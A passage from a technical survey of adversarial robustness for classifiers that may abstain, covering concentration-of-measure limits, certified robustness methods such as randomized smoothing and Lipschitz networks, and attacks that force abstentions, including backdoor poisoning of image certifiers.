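share of images whose prediction a change of size r can alter ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(r/L)²/2).

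At r = 2L this is 83%. A change of size 2L is small compared with a typical image if the generator's input has many coordinates and L is moderate.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues allows any number of outputs, so "don't know" can be one of them. It limits how often a predictor can keep the same output when the input changes slightly, but it does not determine whether the new output is an abstention or another label. The theorem also applies to people, since a person sorting images is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional input cannot describe natural images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also deals with changed predictions, for inputs on a sphere or in a cube, and its result covers even classifiers that make no errors on natural inputs.

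The most general version comes from Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They state it for errors but note that any other "bad event" can take their place, so it covers abstentions as well. For a given distribution and distance, let κ(r) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than r from a set with a probability of at least 1/2. In a concentrated space, κ(r) falls quickly as r grows. The proof has two steps:

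1. Let B be the set of failures, with probability p, and choose a distance a for which κ(a) is less than p. Suppose that at most half of all inputs were within a of B. The rest would form a set S with a probability of at least 1/2, so all but a share κ(a) of inputs would be within a of S. Since p is larger than κ(a), some input in B would be within a of S. But S contains only inputs further than a from B, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs are within a of B.
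2. This enlarged set has a probability above 1/2. Enlarging it by a further distance b leaves out at most a share κ(b) of inputs.

An attacker with r = a + b can therefore cause a failure on at least a fraction 1 − κ(b) of inputs. The proof needs no assumption about the classifier or the shape of B.

One of their examples is an input with d independent features, with distance measured by the number of features changed (the Hamming distance). A known inequality bounds the share of inputs further than r from B by e^(−r²/d)/p. Suppose B is the set of files on which a malware detector abstains, and it makes up 1% of all files (p = 0.01). With 100 independent features, the inequality guarantees that an attacker can force abstention on 99% of files by changing at most 31 features. With 10,000 features, the attacker needs to change at most 304, and with a million, at most 3,035, or 0.3% of them.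 These numbers don't apply directly to real files, because their features depend on one another.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetry to study convolutional networks with random weights. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) discuss isoperimetry as an assumption behind a different kind of limit, on how few parameters a robust network can have.

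### Are real images concentrated?

Gilmer and colleagues already doubted that the geometric limit carried over to handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from an MNIST image. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average. MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, so a half-space facing one of the directions of greatest variation stays far from most digits.

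Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched systematically for such sets. For L-infinity changes, their program grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, covered the clusters with boxes, and took everything outside the boxes as the region of failures. They then used test images to measure how much natural probability the region had before and after they enlarged it by the radius:

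| Images | Radius | Region | Enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

At a radius of 8/255, the geometry of CIFAR-10 does not rule out a predictor that fails on about 6% of clean images and 18% of attacked ones. A better search could find a region that grows even less. The estimates provably converge to the true limit if the numbers of boxes and images increase together at suitable rates.

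Mahloujifar and colleagues also looked for a region to compare with the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which erred on 12.70% of clean images and 52.96% of attacked ones. Their region grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. They concluded that concentration was not the only reason for the network's weakness. Later progress supports this conclusion, since the current leader on RobustBench does much better than the 2017 network on both clean and attacked images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) gives more accurate estimates of the limit, and according to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), these strengthen the conclusion.

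But the search ignores labels, so its results are probably too optimistic for a reliable predictor. At a radius of 0.3, the program of Tramèr and colleagues changed 21% of the MNIST digits they tried so that people labelled them differently. Unless the training data determine exactly where the true label changes between the old digit and the new one, a reliable predictor has to abstain somewhere between them. Its forced rate would then be around 21% or more, about three times the 7.24% in the table. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* likewise concludes that labels are essential for estimating the limit.

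*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) criticizes the smooth generator that Fawzi and colleagues assumed, arguing that their framework requires examples of different classes to be close together in the generator's input space. Real classes may instead lie on separate, thin surfaces in the space of images.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier requires at least one class to place nearly all of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two tightly packed classes could still lie next to each other.

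Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the condition on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures. They shrank the same images to several sizes and measured the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most. With the box's volume written as e^(−λd), a larger λ means a more tightly packed class. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and it also rose with image size in the other two collections. These values are rough because the program needed at least 30,000 images per class, and most of these were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies.

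Such tight packing makes the theorem for inputs in a cube useless. That theorem says that at least

1 − U · e^(−πr²) / (2πr)

of a class is misclassified or within r of a changed prediction, where U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1 and the bound is 99.3% at r = 1. For a class of seeds with λ = 0.80 and 3,072 coordinates, U is at least e^2,458. The bound then guarantees nothing until r is about 28, half the distance between opposite corners of the cube.

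Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked four network designs, with and without defences, and found that larger images were easier to attack. They measured each change to an image by its mean square, the average of the squared change over all colour values. For an undefended network built on the image model CLIP, the mean square needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images was 1.74 millionths at 64 by 64 pixels and 0.173 millionths at 400 by 400.

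Whether this makes the attack easier depends on the measure. The larger images have 39 times as many colour values, so the total L2 change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. An attacker with a fixed L2 radius would have found the larger images harder to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### When natural inputs never cause an abstention

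If the error rate p is zero, the isoperimetric bound is also zero. With unlimited training data, one of the simpler networks of Gilmer and colleagues learned to separate the two spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million examples, it did have them, although its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that separates the spheres almost perfectly from a modest amount of data, even under attack.

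However, a clean abstention rate of zero does not guarantee a low forced rate. Suppose a predictor for the two spheres abstains on every input at a distance between 1.1 and 1.2 from the centre, and answers correctly everywhere else. No natural input is in that range, so the predictor's clean rate is zero. The range is 0.1 away from both spheres, so an attacker with r = 0.09 can't force any abstentions, but one with r = 0.1 can force abstention on every input. Isoperimetry does not predict this jump, because it applies only to failures that have some natural probability.

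### If the nearby input is hard to find

These results show that a nearby failure exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Cryptography relies on problems whose solutions exist but take too long to compute, and researchers have asked whether a predictor could be protected in a similar way.

For independent features and Hamming distance, it can't. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that changes about √d features and runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of d. It works if the initial failure rate is a constant such as 1%. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended this to much rarer failures, with a probability as low as 1 divided by a power of d. To reach a failure from all but a share q of inputs,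 their attack changes at most a constant times

√(d · ln(1/(pq)))

features, which is the best possible up to the constant.

Their algorithm goes through the features in order. At each one, it estimates how likely the finished input is to be a failure, given the values fixed so far. It changes the feature if another value would raise that probability by a large enough factor. Trying random inputs near the original would usually find no failures. Etesami and colleagues proved that an efficient attack has to test some inputs far from the original, even though the failure it is looking for must be close.

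Such an attack is easier to carry out against a reliable predictor than against one that errs, because the attacker can recognise an abstention just by submitting the input and seeing the answer "don't know". Recognising an error requires knowing the true label of every input tested, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume that the attacker can look it up.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed that computational limits can help for other distributions. They start with any classifier that is vulnerable to small changes and attach a digital signature to each input, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. The input also carries the public key, encoded so that a limited number of changes can't turn it into a different key. The new classifier answers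 if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input.

To cause an error, an attacker would have to alter the input and produce a valid signature for the altered version. An attacker with unlimited time could do this by trying every possible signature. A polynomial-time attacker can't if the signature scheme is secure, so such an attacker leaves the error rate practically unchanged. The earlier attacks don't work because the signature depends on the rest of the input, so the features aren't independent.

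Garg and colleagues do not count the rejection of an altered input as a success for the attacker. If they did, the attacker would almost always succeed, because changing a single bit of the signed data invalidates the signature. The forced abstention rate is thus nearly 100% at the smallest possible radius. A mail filter built this way would never let altered malware through, but anyone able to alter messages in transit could also block all legitimate mail.

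They also constructed a problem in which the classifier always answers. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. A polynomial-time attacker can't create a valid copy or spoil all the existing ones within the allowed number of changes. With unlimited time, the attacker could find a valid signature for every input labelled 0 and so cause errors on half of all inputs. Computational limits can therefore, in principle, protect against errors without letting the attacker force abstentions. But the problem is artificial, because the signature determines the label.

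Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification can have this kind of protection. They proved that such protection would require some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, to be hard to solve even on average. The usual gradient attacks are already fast against today's undefended image networks.

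## How certified robustness differs

A reliable predictor's guarantee depends on an assumption about the true labelling rule. Certified robustness requires no such assumption, because it concerns only the predictor. A certificate at an input x consists of a radius R and a proof that the predictor's answer, f(x), stays the same everywhere within that distance:

if d(x, z) ≤ R, then f(z) = f(x).

The certification condition does not use the true label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong label to everything nearby. They write that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at prediction time, and that "no current paradigm comes close". Reliable predictors can guarantee correctness without the true label, but only because they assume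 that the labels follow a rule from a known class.

### Stability, correctness and availability

Certificates usually describe a classifier that always answers. But no method finds a large enough certificate for every input, so a cautious engineer makes the system abstain wherever the certificate is missing or too small. Users of such a system may want to know three things about an answer:

- Stability: no change within r would produce a different label.
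- Correctness: the label is right.
- Availability: no change within r would make the system abstain.

A robustness certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. A program that labels every chest scan "healthy" always gives the same answer, so its certificates have infinite radius, but it is wrong about every tumour. Balcan and colleagues use a constant function like this one to explain why their guarantee is stronger than a certificate. Certificates against poisoned training data have the same limitation. Balcan, Blum and colleagues describe a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative". Poisoning cannot change its predictions, so it can be certified against every poisoning attack.

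The loan predictor shows the opposite combination, since its answers are correct but not always stable. It never errs under the true label loss, but an attacker with r = 0.02 can change its refusal of a loan at 0.496 into an abstention or an approval.

More training data would not help here. Even if the bank knew that the cutoff was exactly 0.5, a system that answers only when certified to 0.02 would have to abstain on scores between 0.48 and 0.52, because each is within 0.02 of a score with the other label. Under the true label loss, a reliable predictor abstains when the data don't determine the label, so it would have no reason to abstain on any of these scores.

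A deployed system computes its certificate on the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose a classifier approves every score of at least 0.5, and an attacker raises an applicant's score from 0.49 to 0.60. The classifier approves the applicant with a valid certificate of radius 0.10, because it approves every score from 0.50 to 0.70. But the attacker moved the score by 0.11, so the original score lies outside the certified range, and the classifier would have refused it.

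If the attacker had moved the score by less than 0.10, the original would have been inside the range and the classifier would have approved it too. So a certificate on a received input guarantees that the attack made no difference if it was smaller than the certified radius. The certificate does not show that the classifier would have been right about the original. The reliability radius under the stability loss guarantees that as well.

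### Proofs from the network's structure

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Its margin, M(x), is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If the scores together are L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. The label therefore cannot change within

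R(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L).

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues examined an ordinary network whose margin on one CIFAR-10 photograph was 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

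Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but the result is usually far too large to be useful for an ordinary network. Engineers therefore give each layer a constant of 1, for instance with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances, and train the network to produce large margins. The attention layers in today's language models have no finite L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built from such layers, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

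Bound propagation is more common for L-infinity changes. A program starts with the range of colour values that the attacker can reach and computes the range of values that each unit in the first layer could take. It then uses those ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and continues up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

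The ranges computed for a network's values are often too wide. Suppose a network computes the same number twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent. If the number can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the computed range is −0.2 to 0.2. Certification can therefore fail even where no adversarial example exists.

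An exact check avoids this problem, but it is NP-complete, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that even the best current verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time, although these networks resist attacks well. Engineers get more certificates by training a network on the propagated bounds.

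How often a certifier succeeds depends strongly on how the network was trained. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) reports tests on handwritten digits at r = 0.05. The certifier succeeded on 3.5% of digits for ordinary networks, 10.9% for adversarially trained ones and 94.8% for networks trained on bounds. All three types averaged over 98% accuracy on clean digits. A system that answered only when it had a certificate would therefore abstain on 89% of digits if it used the adversarially trained network, mostly because the proof failed rather than because the network got the digit wrong.

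### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it only needs to run the classifier on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier is defined as follows:

1. Take any base classifier, preferably one trained on noisy images.
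2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x.
3. For each label, find the probability that the base classifier returns it on the noisy input.
4. Answer with the most probable label. Call its probability p.

With two classes, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

R(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function.

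To see why, suppose that p is all we know about the base classifier, and that an attacker moves the input by a distance s. The most vulnerable base classifier with this p has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that one, the original label keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ ).

This probability is above one half as long as s is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). No larger radius is valid for every base classifier with the same p, because the one with the flat boundary switches labels just beyond this radius. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

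The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality has the same extreme case but requires Gaussian inputs. Here the engineer adds the Gaussian noise, so the guarantee holds for any input.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise has an L2 length of about 28, while certified radii are around 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of clean images and certifiably right on 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, the clean accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of images were certifiably right even at a radius of 3.

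The best noise level σ varies from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image and another to label it. The certificate is valid as long as the chosen σ stays the same for nearby inputs, so the overall radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. Each prediction took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

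Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their prediction procedure runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the labels. If the most common label isn't clearly ahead of the runner-up, the procedure abstains. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of clean ImageNet images when n was 100, on 4% when n was 1,000 and on 1% when n was 10,000.

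Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the procedure abstain, even with a change smaller than the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, and a move of length 1 can lower p to 0.63. The smoothed classifier's label stays the same, but with two classes and 100 copies, the procedure abstains unless the top label gets at least 67 votes, which happens only about one time in five. With 10,000 copies, it would almost never abstain on this input.

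A separate procedure computes certificates. It estimates the top label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses another 100,000 to find a lower bound, with 99.9% confidence, on the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy that label. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the corresponding radius. Otherwise it abstains. One certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet on 2019 hardware.

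### How far an attacker has to move the input

Suppose a system answers only if the certified radius R(x) is at least r, and that for now it can compute R(x) exactly. An attacker who moves an input by less than r cannot make the system return a different label from the one the smoothed classifier gives the original input. The attacker may still be able to make the system abstain by moving the input to a point where the radius is below r.

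The formula for the probability after a move shows how fast the radius can shrink. A move of length s lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most s/σ. Multiplying by σ gives

R(z) ≥ R(x) − d(x, z).

So if R(x) is at least 2r and the attacker moves the input by at most r, the radius is still at least r at the altered input, and the system answers with the same label. An attacker can force an abstention only on inputs with a radius below 2r. Therefore

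Pr[ R(x) < r ] ≤ forced abstention rate ≤ Pr[ R(x) < 2r ].

The left-hand side is the clean abstention rate. An engineer can estimate both limits from unlabelled natural inputs without running a single attack.

For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the cases are:

| p on the original input | Radius | Lowest radius after a move of 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.66 | the system always answers |
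| 0.977 | 1.00 | 0.50 | the system only just answers |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.14 | the attacker may force an abstention |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | below 0 | the system abstains even without an attack |

At p = 0.9, the attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's label by moving the input 0.5, because that label keeps a probability of at least 0.61. But a move of just over 0.14 may make the system abstain. Making it return the other label would take a move of at least 1.14, about eight times as far.

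The attacker might fail to force an abstention at p = 0.9, because the radius shrinks at the maximum rate only if the base classifier behaves as if its boundary were flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. With a real network, p may fall more slowly.

The same argument works for other certificates. The Lipschitz radius M(x) / (√2 · L) also falls by at most the distance the input moves. In interval bound propagation, the box of radius r around an altered input lies inside the box of radius 2r around the original, and a box inside another never produces wider ranges. So if the interval check succeeds at 2r on the original, it succeeds at r on the altered input. Some tighter methods choose a new approximation for each box, so they may not have this property. The method of Sun and colleagues has it because its choice of σ cannot change within the certified distance and both of its radii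 shrink by at most the distance the input moves.

Estimating p by sampling weakens the guarantee slightly. The procedure uses a lower bound on p, so the radius it computes is usually a little smaller than the true radius. If an image has a true radius of 1, the worst move of 0.5 leaves a true radius of 0.5, and the estimate almost always falls below that. To keep the chance of abstaining at 0.1%, the original image needs a true radius of about 1.015 with 100,000 noisy copies and about 1.16 with 1,000.

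A certificate can also overstate the radius. The chance of this is at most 0.1% per certificate, so an attacker who submits 10,000 inputs could get up to ten overstated certificates on average. Even when all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is limited, because p could still be below 1. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 1.9, so a system with r = 1 could not certify any input to 2r without more noise or more copies.

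### Abstention built into the network

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built abstention into the network. They call a predictor globally robust at r if no two inputs within distance r of each other get different labels, not counting abstentions. Regions with different labels must then be at least r apart, and the predictor abstains in the space between them.

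Their network has an extra output for abstaining. Let j be the class with the highest score and let Kᵢ limit how fast the score of class i can change. The score for abstaining is the largest value, over all other classes i, of

score of i + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r.

The formula takes each rival class's score and adds the most that the rival could gain on the top score within a distance r, assuming the rival's score rises and the top score falls as fast as possible. If the top score is still higher, no rival can overtake it within r, and the network answers. Otherwise it abstains. Abstaining counts as a wrong answer during training, so the network learns to fit the data while keeping its scores from changing too fast. Using r/2 in place of r in this formula is enough to make the network globally robust at r.

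On CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 36/255, the network correctly labelled 77.0% of clean images without abstention, and was both correct and certified on 58.4%. If it abstains whenever it cannot certify its answer, it therefore withholds a correct answer on 18.6% of clean images, even with no attack. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, it was correct on 97.0% of clean images and both correct and certified on 62.8%. A gradient attack reduced MNIST accuracy to 81.9%, so on about 19% of the digits the network withstood the attack but could not be certified.

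Leino and colleagues used the method to certify the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing. They also showed that if a network's local limits certify a finite set of inputs, some other function certifies the same inputs with a single limit for the whole input space, although training may not find that function.

Global robustness does not limit how easily an attacker can force an abstention, and even a network that always abstains meets the definition. Leino and colleagues hoped that the abstention region would contain only unnatural inputs, but this is possible only if natural inputs of different classes are far enough apart. They proved that if a classifier is certified to r on two inputs and gives them different labels, the inputs are more than 2r apart. So if a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are within 2r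 of each other, no classifier can label both correctly and be certified to r on both.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the published code for these networks. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if every certificate were correct. One common weakness is that the method for calculating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the limit too low and the certified radius too large.

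### Attacks that trigger the fallback

If a system passes a share a of inputs to a fallback, such as a slower program or a person, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues note that a person takes at least seconds to classify an image that a model classifies in milliseconds, so an attacker who makes the model abstain more often can easily overload the human fallback.

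Their attacks require the attacker to interfere with training first, so they are not pure evasion attacks. In one version, the attacker adds images amounting to 1% of the training set, each with a small white square in the top left corner and a random label. The network can't learn a consistent label for images with the square, so its scores for them end up close together. At test time, the attacker can make the certifier fail on any image by adding the square.

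For networks trained on bounds, with r = 0.02, the certifier succeeded on 97.2% of clean digits but only 33.8% of digits with the square. The victim would therefore notice almost nothing on clean digits, but if every digit had the square, the fallback would have to handle 66.2% of inputs instead of 2.8%, about 24 times as many. For similarly trained networks that classify German traffic signs, with r = 0.005, the success rate fell from 82.2% to 40.8%.

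An attacker who controls the whole training process can do more damage. Lorenz and colleagues trained networks that correctly labelled 98.6% of digits marked with a square, so a user who checked only the accuracy would have found nothing wrong. At r = 0.05, however, the certifier succeeded on 94.1% of clean digits and on none of those with the square.

The poisoning attack barely reduced certification for one type of network, but this hardly helped the user because most of the predictions were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues trained five networks on bounds, for radii from 0.01 to 0.05, and these averaged only 8.8% accuracy on digits with the square. The network for 0.05 still got certificates on 93.6% of those digits, so most of its certificates must have been for wrong labels. They suspect that training for wide margins, without meaningful labels to learn, made the network predict arbitrary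 labels consistently.

Three existing defences against hidden triggers did little. Two failed to detect the manipulation. The third, which removes inactive parts of the network, at best raised certification on the triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0% for an ordinary network.

The limit based on 2r covers only changes within r, so it doesn't rule out these attacks. A white square on a black background changes some pixels by the full range. Lorenz and colleagues recommend building a fallback that can handle the full load and call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For changes within r, the share of natural inputs with a certified radius below 2r provides such a guarantee, as long as the attacker hasn't also changed the kind of inputs the system receives.

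### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare certified classifiers by their certified accuracy at r, which is the share of labelled test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The best results without randomness for L2 changes come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. They built Lipschitz networks with up to two billion weights, and for CIFAR-10 they also trained on artificially generated images:

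| Test images | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

This is a large improvement at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, where Leino and colleagues reached 58.4% in 2021. The best result without the generated images was 73.2%.

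The CIFAR-10 results come from a single network, so they also show how well it would withstand forced abstentions. If it answered only when certified to a radius of 36/255, it would be correct on 81.7% of clean images. An attacker limited to the same radius could not prevent a correct answer on the 68.6% certified to twice that radius. The attacker could therefore turn correct answers into abstentions on at most 13.1% of all images.

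These radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 256-step scale. The attacker on the RobustBench leaderboard can change an image about 12 times as much in L2 distance, but the leaderboard's robust accuracies are not certified.

Randomized smoothing remains stronger for larger changes on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% at a radius of 1, though each certificate has a small chance of error and the method needs much more computation per image. Sun and colleagues report a further gain of 17.1% at that radius over earlier methods with adaptive noise. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. Its method removes the noise with an image-generating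 model, then trains the classifier to handle that model's errors.

For L-infinity changes, certified networks are still much less accurate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared the leading methods for training on interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, a network needed only 25% certified accuracy and 40% clean accuracy to qualify for the comparison. At that radius, the oldest and simplest method was still the best choice when clean accuracy matters most, while newer methods that add adversarial attacks to training certified more inputs. De Palma narrowed the gap by training certifiable networks to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones, but still describes the loss of clean accuracy as significant.

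Certified accuracy is an average over images whose correct labels the researchers already know. In deployment, the system can compute the radius for a new image but can't check the label. The best CIFAR-10 network gets 7.3% of clean test images wrong, and some of those wrong answers may also have certificates. The published figures don't show how many are certified to 36/255, so the share of answers certified to that radius that are wrong could be anywhere from zero, if none are, to about 8%, if all are.

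A hospital that receives a certified "healthy" result knows that no small change to the scan would have altered it. To find out how often such results are wrong, the hospital has to check a sample of them against doctors' diagnoses, and the error rate it finds applies only to patients and scanners like those in the sample.

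## Whether abstaining correctly is easier than classifying correctly

Detecting an error is usually easier than correcting it. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so each message is 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets something like 010 and knows that an error occurred, but majority vote recovers the original only if a single bit flipped.

Many researchers have hoped for a similar advantage against adversarial examples, since a predictor that abstains on a suspicious image doesn't have to work out what the image showed before the attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if computing time doesn't matter, the option to abstain lets a predictor withstand changes at most twice as large, which is about the same advantage as for the code.

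### Turning abstentions into answers

Tramèr compares classifiers, which always answer, with detectors, which may abstain. A classifier is robust on a natural input x at radius r if it gives the label of x to every z within r of x. A detector is robust on x if it labels x correctly and, for every z within r, either gives the label of x or abstains. Abstaining therefore counts as a failure only when the input is unaltered.

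Suppose a detector is robust at radius r on 90% of natural inputs. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust at radius r/2 on at least 90% of them:

1. Run the detector on the received input z. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it abstains, search within r/2 of z for an input that it answers, and give that answer.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most r/2 to reach z, and the detector is robust on x at radius r. The search will find an input that the detector answers on, because x itself is such an input and is within r/2 of z. Any input the search finds is within r/2 of z and therefore within r of x. Since the detector is robust on x, its answer on that input is the label of x, so the classifier is right.

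Suppose the bank's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff is known to be exactly 0.5, and the bank wants to give every applicant the correct answer for their original score. A detector that abstains between 0.49 and 0.51 fails on the 2% of applicants in that range. If an attacker can move scores by up to r = 0.02, the detector fails on nobody else, because getting from below 0.49 to above 0.51 takes a larger move. Tramèr's construction turns this detector into a classifier with a single cutoff at 0.5, and an attacker with half the radius, 0.01, can push the same 2% of applicants across it. Here, the option to abstain doubles the attack radius the bank can withstand at the same failure rate.

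But an attacker with r = 0.02 can also make the detector abstain on anyone who scores between 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of applicants. Tramèr's definition does not count the additional 4%.

The reverse construction starts from a classifier that is robust at r/2. The detector labels an input z only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within r/2 of z. Suppose the classifier is robust on x, and the detector gives a different label to some z within r of x. The midpoint between x and z is within r/2 of both, so the classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. Such a midpoint exists for L2 and L-infinity distances, but not for every measure of distance. The detector's accuracy on clean inputs is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at r/2, because the detector abstains wherever the classifier isn't robust.

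A certified classifier that abstains whenever it has no certificate is a practical version of this detector. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a separately designed certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier was certifiably right on 39% of images at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, and the detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those radii, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

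Limits on classifiers that hold regardless of computing time also apply to detectors. If every classifier must fail on some share of inputs at radius r, every detector must fail on at least that share at 2r. Tramèr's paper gives r/2 for the detector in this corollary, but the theorem supports only 2r.

### The cost of abstaining more widely

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, 2021) kept a classifier's decision boundaries fixed and studied the effect of enlarging the region where it abstains. Their nominal error is the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier errs or abstains. Adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it labels wrongly, so abstentions under attack don't count as errors.

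Enlarging the region where the predictor abstains provably raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. In the added region, the predictor now abstains on natural inputs that it used to label correctly and on attacked inputs that it used to label wrongly.

For the bank with a known cutoff of 0.5 and an attacker with r = 0.02, the rates are:

| Abstains between | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Forced abstention rate |
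|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.48 and 0.52 | 4% | 0% | 8% |

Here each percentage point of clean abstention removes one point of adversarial error. The last column isn't part of their analysis. Even an extremely narrow abstention range would let the attacker force abstentions on about 4% of applicants.

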